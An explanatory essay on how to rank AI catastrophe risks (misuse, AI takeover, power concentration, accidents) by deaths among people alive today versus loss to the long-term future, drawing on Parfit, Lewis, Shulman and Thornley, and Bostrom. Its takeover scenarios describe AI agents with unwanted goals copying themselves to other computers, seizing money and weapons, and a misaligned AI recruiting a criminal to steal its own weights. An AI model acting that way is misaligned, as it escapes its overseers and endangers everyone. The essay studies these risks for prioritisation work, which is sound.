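# Ranking AI risks by harm to people alive today or by harm to the long-term future

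## What is being ranked, and why the measure of harm matters

Researchers have described several ways artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe. Terrorists could use an AI system to design a disease. AI systems could escape their developers' control and take power. A small group of people could use AI to take permanent control of a country or the whole world. Governments, companies and charities have limited money and staff, so they have to decide which dangers to work on first, and experts disagree about the order.

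Some of that disagreement is about how likely each event is, and some is about how to measure the harm. One measure is the harm to the roughly eight billion people alive now. Another also includes everyone who might live later, perhaps over millions of years. The choice can matter a great deal. A plague that kills a tenth of humanity is an immense loss to people alive today, but the survivors may rebuild. A dictatorship that takes over without killing anyone would add nothing to the death count, but it could ruin most of the future if it lasted forever.

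### Four sources of risk

A source of risk, as the term is used here, is the way an AI catastrophe would come about. There are four.

Misuse means people deliberately using AI to cause harm. For example, a terrorist group could use an AI system to help build a virus deadlier than any natural one, and then release it.

In an AI takeover, AI systems acting against their developers' intentions gain effectively all power. Suppose a company lets AI agents run its servers and its research, and the agents have picked up unwanted goals in training. They copy themselves to other computers and gradually gain control of money, factories and weapons, until no human can overrule them. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) sets out a four-step argument that this could happen: some AI systems become capable enough to be a threat, some of those develop goals that conflict with human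 goals, some seek power to achieve their goals, and humanity ends up disempowered. Every step has to hold, so a takeover of this kind can't be more likely than the least likely step.

AI-enabled power concentration means that a person or small group uses AI to gain control that others cannot reverse. A president might order an automated army to arrest the legislature, knowing that the machines, unlike human soldiers, will not refuse. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists such coups among the routes to this kind of control, along with coups by company insiders who plant hidden instructions in military AI. In the extreme case, one country, one company or even one person ends up with almost all global power. The AI may do exactly what its operators want throughout. Concentrated power is not automatically a catastrophe, though. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points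 out that anyone who predicts disaster from it also has to explain how that power becomes harmful and why the available ways to correct it fail.

Accidents and social breakdown cover cases where nobody, human or machine, is trying to do harm. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) give the example of an AI agent that runs a power grid, doesn't know that a transmission line needs maintenance, overloads it and causes a blackout. A catastrophe would require many such failures to spread through connected systems, or a slower collapse of institutions under mass unemployment and unreliable information. Shah and colleagues think severe harm is much less likely to come from simple AI mistakes than from misuse or from AI that knowingly defies its developers, because ordinary testing works well when there is no adversary. They don't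 make the same claim about harms that arise from the interaction of many people, organisations and AI systems, which they regard as a much bigger category.

Other researchers categorize AI risks differently. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists at least nine schemes, most with two to six headings. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) puts power concentration under "systemic" risks, next to unemployment. Shah and colleagues define misuse as a user acting against the developer's intent, which would leave out a power grab by the developer's own executives. They also warn that real cases will mix categories. For example, a misaligned AI system might recruit a criminal to help it steal its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who ranks the sources of risk has to put such a case under only one heading to avoid counting it twice.

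The ranking also matters in practice because work on one source of risk can make another worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current techniques for making AI follow human goals plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, since an AI system that reliably does what people want will also do it for people who want something terrible. They think techniques without this side effect are possible in principle. Until such techniques exist, a developer who decides how much alignment work to do is judging, knowingly or not, which danger is worse.

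### The ranking rule

The usual way to compare risks is by expected loss: the probability of an outcome multiplied by how bad it would be. A source of risk can lead to several outcomes, so its score is a sum over all of them:

score = (p₁ × L₁) + (p₂ × L₂) + (p₃ × L₃) + …

Here p₁ is the probability that the source produces outcome 1, L₁ is the loss if it does, and so on. According to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the international risk-management standard ISO 31000 recommends much the same rule. The rule gives the size of a danger, but where an extra million dollars would do the most good also depends on how easy each danger is to reduce.

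The size of the losses can affect a ranking of AI risks as much as their probabilities do, though probabilities get most of the attention in public arguments. In late 2025, for example, Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in three anonymous rounds, letting them see each other's reasoning and revise their answers. The experts rated the severity of 24 AI risks on a five-point scale. Assuming no new safety measures, they gave AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks a 21.0% chance of causing "catastrophic" harm within five years, and power centralisation 18.0%. The margins of error overlap heavily, and the average severity ratings were almost identical, at 3.49 and 3.47 out of 5.

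That near-tie depends on what "catastrophic" means. The top level of the scale treated more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, and "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in" as equally bad. Saeri and colleagues say in a footnote that they might not be, and that lock-in might belong closer to 100 million deaths. Suppose it does, and suppose (unrealistically) that every catastrophic case of power centralisation is a lock-in and every catastrophic weapons case kills exactly a million people. With the same probabilities, power centralisation then has an expected loss equivalent to 18 million deaths, against 210,000 for weapons and cyberattacks.

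The top level also has no upper limit, so an attack that kills two million people and an event that kills all eight billion get the same rating, although the second is 4,000 times deadlier. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a stricter threshold, such as 800 million deaths, produced far lower probabilities, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. Those tournaments had different participants, so the threshold probably doesn't account for the whole gap, but a probability of "catastrophe" means little unless the threshold is stated.

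### Death share and future share

Two numbers help separate the measures of loss. The death share, d, is the fraction of people alive today whom a catastrophe kills. The future share, w, is the fraction of the long-term future's value that the catastrophe destroys, on average. For example, if a pandemic has a 1 in 200 chance of leaving civilisation permanently wrecked and otherwise makes no lasting difference, its w is 0.005.

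The figures in this table are illustrative assumptions, not estimates.

| Outcome | Death share d | Future share w |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic, after which survivors rebuild | 0.10 | 0.005 |
| War that kills 99% of people | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| Human extinction | 1 | 1 |
| Permanent dictatorship established without bloodshed | 0 | 0.80 |

The pandemic is a mass-casualty event, meaning a catastrophe that kills many people but leaves survivors, so it has a sizeable d and a tiny w. The dictatorship has a tiny d and a sizeable w. It is a case of value lock-in, in which one regime or set of values becomes fixed for a very long time. It may count as an existential catastrophe, which means extinction or any other permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) puts a permanent dystopia in that category alongside extinction. The dictatorship's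 w of 0.80 would be much lower if the regime turned out to be mild or fell after a century. AI takeover isn't in the table because people disagree about both of its numbers. AI systems that seized power might kill everyone or hardly anyone, and what they did with the future might or might not be worthless.

The choice between d and w as the loss in the rule can change the score of even a single source. Suppose, again only for illustration, that misuse has a 2% chance of causing the pandemic in the table and a 0.1% chance of causing extinction. Its score under d is 0.002 + 0.001 = 0.003, and two-thirds of that comes from the pandemic. Its score under w is 0.0001 + 0.001 = 0.0011, and about 90% of that comes from extinction. Two people who both rank misuse first could therefore have different events in mind.

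People compared mass death with domination long before AI. During the Cold War, they argued over whether it would be better to be "red" or dead, that is, to live under Soviet rule or die in a nuclear war. The philosopher McMahan (1986) thought this greatly oversimplified matters because no real policy offered a straight choice between the two, but he still thought the comparison had its uses. AI policies don't offer a straight choice either. They change the probabilities of outcomes, so the rule multiplies each loss by its probability.

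### Parfit's comparison

The best-known argument about the gap between d and w comes at the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), by the philosopher Derek Parfit. He asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's existing population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He took the second to be worse than the first and the third to be worse still, and asked whether the step from peace to the 99% war is bigger or smaller than the step from the 99% war to extinction.

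Parfit expected most people to say that the step from peace to a war that kills 99% of people is bigger than the step from that war to extinction. If only people who already exist count, they are right. With eight billion people alive, the first step kills 7.92 billion and the second kills another 80 million, so the first is 99 times as large.

Parfit thought the step from the 99% war to extinction was "very much greater" because humanity's future could be so long. Civilisation began a few thousand years ago, and the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years. He compared that whole possible history to a day, of which only a fraction of a second has passed (about 0.4 seconds if civilisation is 5,000 years old). Extinction would eliminate all the rest of that history, while a war that leaves survivors might eliminate only part of it.

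Parfit said that two very different groups would agree with him that extinction is the far greater loss. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, would agree because future people would lose the happiness they would have had. Other people care little about the sum of happiness and a lot about science, art and progress towards a just world. They would agree because they expect the highest achievements to lie in the future.

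Parfit took for granted that the surviving 1% would rebuild. The step to extinction is the bigger one only if w, the share of the future's value that the 99% war destroys, is less than half. With the table's assumed figure of 0.10, the step to extinction is nine times as big as the step from peace to the 99% war. Somebody who expected the survivors to die out, or to stay in poverty forever, could share all of Parfit's values and still reject his answer.

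Parfit's guess about "most people" holds up fairly well. In *The psychology of existential risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) surveyed 2,507 people, made up of members of the public in Britain and the United States and British students. Participants thought that human extinction needs to be prevented, but they did not see it as uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that leaves a few survivors. More of them saw it as uniquely bad when the question prompted them to think about long-term consequences, or when extinction meant giving up a utopian future. Schubert and colleagues concluded that people focus on the immediate death and suffering. So a person who ranks catastrophes by their death toll may simply not have thought about future people, rather than having rejected their claims.

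### Three ethical views

People who hold a person-affecting view believe that an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone. Failing to create a happy person harms nobody, because nobody exists to miss out. By this reasoning, as Parfit (2017) explained, a future without people would be worse for no one, and if everybody chose not to have children and human history ended as a result, nobody would have acted wrongly. An extinction that kills people is still dreadful on this view, because it is dreadful for them. The view often goes with a present-generation valuation, which measures a catastrophe by what people alive today lose, but the two aren't the same. Someone might count only present losses because they doubt that anyone can predict the far future, and others do it to keep a project manageable. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out when to build superintelligent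 AI from a person-affecting stance. He originally planned an impersonal analysis as well, but left it for future work.

People who hold the total view believe that adding a happy life makes the world better, as extending one does. To compare two possible histories, they add up the wellbeing of everyone who ever lives in each. On this view, extinction is bad both for the people it kills and because it prevents all the happy lives that would have followed. The total view also implies what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than ten billion people with excellent lives. Parfit rejected the total view for this reason, so his verdict on the two wars doesn't depend on it. He also rejected person-affecting principles, and admitted in 1984 that he hadn't found a theory to replace the two.

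Longtermism is the view that an action's effects on the long-term future are among the most important things about it, because the future could contain far more value than the present. A longtermist valuation measures a catastrophe mainly by w. Longtermists needn't hold the total view. Parfit's lovers of art and science, for example, could be longtermists without caring about the number of happy lives. Someone can also hold the total view without being a longtermist, because they expect humanity's future to be short whatever anyone does, or think that nobody today can reliably influence it.

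### How much of the disagreement is ethical?

Two people can rank the four sources differently because one counts future people and the other doesn't. They can also agree on ethics but disagree about facts, such as whether AI systems that took over would kill people, whether a dictatorship backed by AI would ever fall, or how often a civilisation recovers after losing most of its population. Evidence can in principle narrow the factual disagreements, but it won't settle whether unborn people count. The central question is how much of the disagreement over ranking is ethical and how much is factual.

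Two studies of a related dispute, over how dangerous AI is overall, suggest that ethics plays a fairly small part in it. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast and find where optimists and pessimists about existential risk disagree. Of the root disagreements, meaning those that don't stem from another disagreement, 40.1% were about causes, 25.7% were about forecasts and 11.1% were about values. Guests often leave their values unstated, and the method may miss some of these even though it tries to fill them in.

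The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* points to the same conclusion. Over eight weeks in 2023, 22 forecasters and experts tried to work out why they disagreed. At the end, the median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% among the sceptics. The institute traced the gap to different expectations, such as how soon AI would far surpass humans and how hard it would be to kill everyone, and to broader differences in worldview, such as how much to trust long theoretical arguments.

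Neither study had people rank the sources of risk against each other, and values may well matter more in such a ranking. Ranking misuse against power concentration requires deciding whether a bloodless dictatorship would be worse than a plague, while arguing about the chance of extinction does not.

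## Counting the deaths of people alive today

If we judge catastrophes by their death tolls, a plague is clearly worse than a bloodless dictatorship. Some philosophers defend this measure by arguing that nobody has a duty to create happy people. Other writers leave that question open and argue that a democratic government has to justify its spending to its current citizens.

### Making people happy

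In *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, the philosopher Narveson (1967) rejects the common objection that utilitarianism would oblige people to have as many happy children as they could. As he understood utilitarianism, you have a duty to do something only if some person's happiness depends on it. If a couple decide against having a child who would have been happy, their decision makes nobody less happy. If they have the child, the birth doesn't make the child happier, because there was no child beforehand to compare with.

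Narveson imagined a king who tells the people of Fervia that their country is about to become much happier, because it is annexing a city of very happy Martians. Average happiness would go up, but no Fervian would have reason to celebrate. He also compared creating happy people to making promises. People ought to keep their promises, but nobody thinks they ought to make as many as possible to have more to keep.

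Parfit's *On Doing the Best for Our Children* described Narveson's principle as "person-affecting" rather than "impersonal", and the first term is still used. Narveson later summarized the idea: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." The philosopher Broome (2005) called this our most common intuition and said he shared it.

Narveson's reasoning avoids some extreme demands to put tiny reductions in extinction risk ahead of people alive today. Thornley's *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* describes a donor with $4,500 who can save a child from malaria, giving the child another 70 years of life. She can instead fund a group that works against nuclear war, raising humanity's chance of surviving the century by one in ten quadrillion. If survival would lead to a hundred quadrillion good lives, the second gift adds ten lives on average, or 700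 years of life, so it is better on the total view. Thornley rejects person-affecting views, but he thinks they offer perhaps the most natural way to justify saving the child.

Narveson later softened his position. In *Population and Having Children Now*, he agreed that the existence of people leading good lives is normally a good thing. He still denied that life is a benefit to the person who receives it and that anyone has a duty to provide it.

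### What governments can justify to voters

Shulman and Thornley make a political argument for ordinary cost-benefit analysis in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025). They consider a government that treats the absence of future generations as an overwhelming loss. It would have to accept extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in existential risk. For example, it might raise taxes and cut medical care to build underground colonies whose residents train to restart civilisation and never see anyone else. Voters would not keep such a government in office. Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which US agencies already use, would require far smaller sacrifices from people alive today and still justify much more spending on preventing catastrophes than happens now.

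They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from an engineered pandemic, and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. Together these give about a 17% chance of an event that kills at least five billion people, or 1.85% over the next decade. They then propose a package of measures, including prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, and AI safety research, which they expect to cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They judge that it would cut the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. For Americans, the benefit works out like this:

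- The catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's population, so the package lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points.
- Across 330 million Americans, that saves about 181,500 lives on average.
- At $7 million a life, the lowest figure that the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- The benefit comes up to ten years after the cost. Discounting it by 7% a year leaves $646 billion.

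About 80% of the benefits, or $517 billion, go to Americans who are already alive, so the package is worth its cost even if benefits to everyone else are ignored. Under assumptions that Shulman and Thornley find more reasonable, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

The weakest step is the 0.1-point reduction, which is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley defend it by arguing that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand ways the world might turn out, which they call a low bar. On their cautious figures, the package fails the test if the true reduction is below about 0.06 points. They also treat all of Ord's 10% estimate for AI as a chance of at least five billion deaths, although an existential catastrophe from AI might kill far fewer people. Excluding AI lowers the estimated risk for the century from 17% to about 8%.

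The case for the pandemic measures doesn't depend on these forecasts. By one estimate COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth up to $32 billion a year. Shulman and Thornley expect the measures to cost less than that.

Counting the deaths of people alive today also changes which risks come first. Ord puts the chance of full-scale nuclear war this century at 5%, but the chance that nuclear war permanently destroys humanity's potential at only 0.1%. Preventing nuclear war is therefore a much better way to save lives soon than to protect the long-term future. Shulman and Thornley expect that a strongly longtermist government with a fixed budget would move money from nuclear risk to AI and pandemics. Such a government would probably also give lower priority to AI misuse that kills many people without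 ending civilisation.

Shulman and Thornley think the practical difference would be small, though, because many of the best measures protect both people alive today and the long-term future, and because each extra measure achieves less than the one before. For illustration, they suppose a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen spreads and a 10% chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe, which gives a combined risk of 1%. Safer research that halved the chance of a spread would cut this risk by half a percentage point, but by only a quarter of a point if an early-warning system had already halved the chance that a spread causes a catastrophe. A large overlap is plausible, but they illustrate it with a sketch in which the positions of the measures are provisional, not with a costed list.

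Taken strictly, this argument supports counting only a government's own citizens, not everyone alive. It also gives the future some weight, because many citizens care about it. If Americans are each willing to pay $5 a year to help humanity recover from a disaster, Shulman and Thornley think the government should spend that $1.65 billion a year on refuges.

### People alive now and people who will exist anyway

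Person-affecting views differ over whose losses count. Presentists count only people who exist now, while necessitarians count everyone who will exist whatever we do, including people born later. Gregory Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, illustrates the difference with a bomb on a thousand-year timer. A presentist has no objection to planting it, since everyone alive now will be dead when it goes off, but a necessitarian objects because it will kill people who would have existed anyway.

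The table shows how much this matters over shorter periods. For illustration, it assumes that the world always has eight billion people, that ages are evenly spread, and that the catastrophe kills everyone, all of whom would otherwise have lived to exactly 80.

| Years until the catastrophe | Life-years lost by people alive now | Life-years lost by everyone alive at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 320 billion | 320 billion |
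| 10 | 245 billion | 320 billion |
| 20 | 180 billion | 320 billion |
| 40 | 80 billion | 320 billion |
| 80 | 0 | 320 billion |

For a presentist, a later catastrophe is a smaller loss, because fewer of today's people would still be alive and those who were would have fewer years left. If a presentist expects a terrorist attack using AI in ten years and an AI takeover in forty, and thinks the two are equally likely and would each kill everyone, the attack would count about three times as much as the takeover. A different forecast of when dangerous AI will arrive could reverse that ranking.

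Necessitarianism is harder to apply than it sounds because, as a commenter on *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* pointed out, small changes to the world alter who will be conceived. A large policy changes when people meet and have children, so before long it produces an entirely different set of people. Hardly anyone born after that will exist "whatever we do", so the view becomes close to presentism. Another participant agreed that this is a difficulty, but thought people with person-affecting sympathies would rather try to solve it than accept that a destructive act stops being wrong if the destruction comes late enough.

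### Why mass killing by misuse ranks high

On a present-generation valuation, the score rises in proportion to the number of deaths, with no extra penalty for killing the last survivors. An event that kills a tenth of humanity therefore ranks equally with extinction if it is ten times as likely.

Shulman and Thornley cite a 2008 survey of participants at a conference on global catastrophes. The median participant gave a 10% chance that an engineered pandemic would kill at least a billion people before 2100, and a 2% chance that one would cause extinction. If we treat these as one person's forecast, extinction contributes 0.02 to the expected share of people killed. The other 8% covers pandemics that kill at least an eighth of today's population but leave survivors, so it contributes between 0.01 and 0.08. Pandemics with survivors therefore account for between a third and four-fifths of the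 expected deaths. If each of them destroyed 0.5% of the future's value, like the illustrative pandemic in the first table, they would make up only about 2% of the expected loss to the long-term future. The survey is old, and it didn't specifically cover AI-assisted pandemics.

A biological attack, the usual example of catastrophic misuse, could cause anything from a local outbreak to extinction, and counting deaths gives weight to every outcome in that range. AI takeover gets its full weight only if it kills most people. Power concentration scores close to zero unless the new rulers commit massacres or the measure also includes forgone benefits.

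AI takeover can still rank above misuse when only the deaths of people alive today count. For example, if there were a 5% chance of a takeover that kills everyone and a 20% chance that misuse causes a plague that kills a tenth of humanity, the expected deaths would be 5% of humanity from the takeover and 2% from the plague.

### Lewis's estimate

As far as Lewis knew, nobody before 2018 had worked out what preventing extinction was worth on a person-affecting view. He started with 7.6 billion people, an average age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5 years. If everyone died tomorrow, they would lose 32.5 years each on average, or 247 billion life-years in total. He then assumed a 1% risk of extinction, spread evenly over the century, and that spending $1 billion a year would cut it to 0.99%. Each $1 billion would save about 330,000 life-years on average.

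Simple division gives about $3,000 per life-year, but Lewis entered his inputs as ranges and reported a mean of $9,200, with a range from $1,500 to $26,000. The mean can be well above the simple division because the cost per life-year is very high in scenarios where the money achieves little. For comparison, the malaria donation in Thornley's example costs about $64 per life-year. Lewis concluded that preventing extinction was probably not the best buy on a person-affecting view, but still compared well with extra spending on healthcare in rich countries.

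He had counted only extinction. One commenter replied that most work against extinction also prevents smaller disasters, and that counting these might multiply the benefit by ten because they are much more likely. That is believable for nuclear war. Using Ord's figures and assuming a full-scale war would kill five billion people, expected deaths are about 30 times higher than if only existential catastrophes are counted. For engineered pandemics, the 2008 survey implies that those that kill at least a billion people but leave survivors add at most four times the expected deaths from extinction. AI-assisted bioterrorism is closer to the pandemic case, so the commenter may well be right that most of the benefit comes from preventing catastrophes short of extinction, but a factor of ten looks too high.

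Lewis's population figures are only slightly out of date. If there are now eight billion people with 40 years left each, the total is 320 billion life-years, which would cut his cost per life-year by about a quarter. His assumed 1% risk affects the result far more. Lewis called it conservative, and another commenter suggested 5% before 2100. In the Forecasting Research Institute's exercise, the worried group's estimate was 20%, which would change his $9,200 to about $460, and the sceptics' was 0.12%, which would change it to about $77,000. This conversion is rough because the estimates were for existential catastrophe, which needn't kill everyone. Lewis also suspected that the risk was lower now than it would be later, which makes prevention today less valuable to a presentist. Someone who expects dangerous AI within a decade or two would make the opposite adjustment.

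Lewis's assumption about what a billion dollars buys was a guess too, and other guesses give very different answers. One commenter supposed that AI had a 10% chance of killing everyone within 50 years, and that a single extra billion for safety research would cut that risk by a hundredth, to 9.9%. That comes to $125 per life saved, compared with $3,000 to $7,000 or more for a leading malaria charity. Lewis and the commenter both counted the interests of living people, but their estimates differed by a factor of hundreds because the commenter assumed ten times the risk, and assumed that a billion dollars would do what Lewis thought would take a billion every year for a century.

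### Choices that change who is born

The best-known objection to person-affecting views is the non-identity problem, which Parfit made famous. In Thornley's version, you can create Healthy, whose life will have a wellbeing of 100, or a different person, Unhealthy, whose life will have a wellbeing of 1 and be barely worth living. Creating Unhealthy isn't worse for her, since otherwise she wouldn't exist, and it isn't worse for Healthy, who then never exists. On what Thornley calls narrow views, you may therefore create either, which many people find hard to believe.

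The non-identity problem matters for AI because a catastrophe would change who is born. Suppose a dictator takes power this decade, and everyone alive in 2200 is poor and afraid as a result. The takeover also changes which couples meet, so none of those people would have existed without it. If their lives are barely worth living, the takeover was not worse for any of them.

Some philosophers reply with "wide" views, which match people in one outcome with counterparts in the other, even when they are different people. Healthy and Unhealthy then count as counterparts, so you ought to create Healthy. This gives the answer most people want, but it is hard to reconcile with the original idea that an outcome can only be better if it is better for someone.

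Under a wide view, the ranking of two catastrophes can depend on whether they are compared with each other or with a better future. Measured against a free future, a permanent dictatorship is a greater loss than extinction next year. Each citizen of the dictatorship has a counterpart in the free future who lives better, and these losses add up over thousands of generations. Extinction falls short of the free future only by what people alive now lose, because the later generations don't exist. But when the two catastrophes are compared directly, extinction is worse if life under the dictator is worth living, because it kills everyone alive and spares nobody any misery. Thornley notes that views which compare outcomes in pairs usually need an extra rule for choices among three or more options. Here, the choice of rule could decide which catastrophe ranks higher.

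### Happy lives and miserable lives

Some person-affecting views imply that creating a miserable person does no harm, just as creating a happy one does no good. Thornley gives an example against these views, in which Nikita makes existing people slightly worse off to prevent the creation of a huge number of people with awful lives. If those possible people don't matter, she has acted wrongly, yet she seems to have acted well.

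Most people with person-affecting sympathies therefore want an asymmetry. In *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*, Frick (2014) defends the view that there is a strong reason not to create a life that won't be worth living, but no reason to create a life just because it will be. Narveson had justified this asymmetry in 1967 by arguing that a person breaks the duty not to inflict misery only if there is somebody on whom they have inflicted it. Parents who knowingly have a child who is bound to suffer break that duty, but a couple who don't have a happy child break no duty, because there is no child whom they have failed. In his later paper, Narveson mostly gave up the claim that parents can harm a child by creating it, and objected instead to the costs they impose on other people.

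The asymmetry creates a problem for judging extinction. Any long future will contain some miserable lives. If these count against it and the happy ones don't count in its favour, then the future is bad overall, and the misery in a large enough future would outweigh eight billion deaths. A plague that killed everyone might then be better than one that killed half, because it would prevent that misery. One commenter on Lewis's post thought that somebody fully committed to such a view should probably want the risk of extinction to go up.

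The reply is that good lives can offset bad ones without anyone having a reason to create the good ones. Thornley distinguishes "very hard" views, on which no number of happy new lives can make up for one miserable new life, from "hard" and "soft" views, on which happy new lives can do so if they are good enough. On a hard or soft view, letting humanity continue can be permissible. Counting only the deaths of people alive today avoids the problem by ignoring both future misery and future happiness.

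In another of Thornley's examples, which involves no deaths, everyone alive will have a wonderful life, but there will be no later generations unless you accept the small pain of scratching your finger. On hard views you must not scratch it, and on soft views you don't have to. The example is a strong reason to give future people some weight, which Narveson's later paper arguably allows. It doesn't settle how much weight, and with enough future people even a small weight for each would outweigh everyone alive.

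### Splitting people in two

Thornley's main argument uses a case from Parfit in which a surgeon divides Anna's brain and puts each half into a copy of her body. Both resulting people, Lefty and Righty, have all of Anna's memories and her character.

| Option | Anna before the split | Lefty | Righty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 80 | – | – |
| Split A | 70 | 100 | 100 |
| Split B | 10 | 90 | 10 |
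| Split C | 10 | 60 | 60 |

A person-affecting theorist has to decide whether Lefty and Righty are new people, whose happiness doesn't count in the ordinary way. If they are, only Anna's own 80 and 70 matter, and on a hard view the surgeon must not perform Split A. But Split A looks much better for Anna. If only Lefty woke up, Anna would have survived and had a wonderful life, and it is hard to see how Righty also waking up could make that a loss.

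Counting each of them as half new doesn't work either. Split C would then score 10 + 30 + 30 = 70, which is less than the 80 for no split. But Split B is better for Anna than no split, since she would have 10 and then 90 as Lefty, and Righty's existence takes nothing from her. Split C has a higher total than Split B and shares it more equally, so it seems even better for her.

The remaining option is to count Lefty and Righty in full, as continuations of Anna. But then person-affecting views have much the same unwelcome results as the total view. If humans reproduced by splitting, people alive now might have to give up nearly everything that makes their lives good for a less than one in a million chance of having a vast number of happy descendants. Thornley concludes that there is little reason to prefer a person-affecting view, since much of its appeal was that it avoided such demands.

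One reply is that these results come from adding up wellbeing or multiplying it by tiny probabilities, and that a person-affecting theorist can reject those rules. Thornley answers that a defender of an impersonal view can reject them too. A better reply is that the sacrifice is much less objectionable in the fission case, because the people who make it are the ones who might benefit. Thornley says this makes little difference to him, since the sacrifice is still enormous and the odds are still tiny, and he admits he has no further argument. People who think it matters a great deal who benefits can reasonably reject his conclusion, since that belief is what drew them to a person-affecting view.

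## What people alive today would lose besides their lives

Someone who cares only about people alive today can still think that an AI takeover that killed no one would be a disaster. If advanced AI goes well, it might cure most diseases, slow or reverse ageing, and make nearly everyone rich. If AI systems seized power and used the world's resources for something else, people alive today would lose the longer and better lives they would have had. These forgone benefits matter for ranking risks because a takeover could deny them to everybody, while a plague denies them mainly to the people it kills.

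### The loss per person

Suppose that people alive today would live another B years on average if AI went well, and b years otherwise. In a takeover, the death share d is killed at once, and each of those people loses B years. The rest survive but live b years instead of B, so each loses B − b. The average loss per person is:

takeover: dB + (1 − d)(B − b)

In a mass-casualty event caused by misuse, the dead also lose B years each. If the survivors rebuild and AI then goes well for them, they lose nothing:

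mass-casualty event: dB

Bostrom uses 40 years for b, which is roughly the world's life expectancy of 73 minus its median age of just over 30. He uses 1,400 years for B because he assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would lead to medicine that keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. In rich countries, about 0.07% of healthy people in their early twenties die each year, mostly from accidents and other external causes. If that risk never rose with age, people would live about 1/0.0007, or 1,400, years on average.

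For illustration, if a takeover killed half of humanity and a misuse attack killed 5%, the average loss per person would be 700 + 680 = 1,380 years for the takeover and 70 years for the attack. If we count only current lifespans, the losses are 20 years and 2 years. Including forgone benefits raises the ratio of takeover losses to attack losses from 10 to about 20.

Including forgone benefits makes a far bigger difference for a bloodless takeover. People would lose nothing if we count only their current lifespans, but 1,360 years each if we include those benefits. If the takeover killed everyone, they would lose 1,400 years each, only 3% more. Someone who accepts these numbers has little reason to care whether the AI systems would kill people, at least when deciding how bad a takeover would be.

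AI-enabled power concentration could also cause losses this large. If a dictator kept the new medicine from everyone outside a small circle, those excluded would lose about 1,360 years each. If he let half the population have it, the average loss would be 680 years, still nearly ten times the loss from the attack. But rulers might well share treatments that cost them almost nothing, and then the loss would be small.

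### What the derivation assumes

The table shows how the results change under different assumptions. All the figures are illustrative, and the losses are in years per person.

| Assumption | Takeover that kills half | Attack that kills 5% | Ratio | Bloodless takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B = 1,400 and b = 40 | 1,380 | 70 | 20 | 1,360 |
| AI adds only 20 years of life (B = 60) | 40 | 3 | 13 | 20 |
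| Without the catastrophe, AI has only a 10% chance of going well | 156 | 8.8 | 18 | 136 |
| Survivors of the takeover get the longer lives anyway | 700 | 70 | 10 | 0 |
| The attack delays the benefits of AI by two years | 1,380 | 133 | 10 | 1,360 |

The 1,400-year figure looks like the most doubtful assumption, but even a 10% chance of such long lives would still make the takeover about 18 times as bad as the attack.

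Two other assumptions matter more. The first is that the survivors of an attack still get the benefits of AI on time. An attack that killed 400 million people would probably disrupt research and trade, and governments might respond by banning the technology involved. If people have a remaining life expectancy of 40 years, roughly 2.5% of them die each year while they wait, so each survivor loses about 66 years on average with a two-year delay. That almost doubles the total loss from the attack and brings the ratio back to 10.

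The second assumption is that people who survive a takeover live ordinary lives. If the AI systems cared about humans even slightly, they might hand over cures for ageing, because this would take few of their resources. The case against a bloodless takeover would then largely disappear. But survivors might instead be enslaved or mistreated, and some could be worse off than if they had died. The AI systems might also have valuable lives of their own, but a present-generation valuation does not count those.

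### Why the same premise counts against long delay

People alive today would also lose 1,360 years each if superintelligence were never built, the same number as in a takeover that killed no one. Anyone who ranks takeover high because of the benefits people would miss therefore has a strong reason to want those benefits soon.

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient with severe heart disease. The patient may die on the operating table, but without the operation he will still die, just later. Bostrom thinks this comparison is better than Russian roulette, which some critics of AI companies use. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most such deaths.

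His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Suppose a launch has a probability x of killing everyone, and otherwise gives people 1,400 years each. Launching raises life expectancy if:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds whenever x is below about 97%, because the forgone benefits are 1,360 of the total 1,400. That share follows from the assumption that lives would become 35 times longer.

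The 97% is the probability that everyone dies, not of a takeover. If a takeover killed half of humanity and left the rest with ordinary lives, launching would raise life expectancy unless the chance of a takeover exceeded 98.6%. If a takeover killed nobody, even a certain takeover would leave people no worse off than never building the technology. Bostrom notes that on his assumptions the highest tolerable chance of misaligned superintelligence could plausibly be 100%, because it is far from certain that everyone would die.

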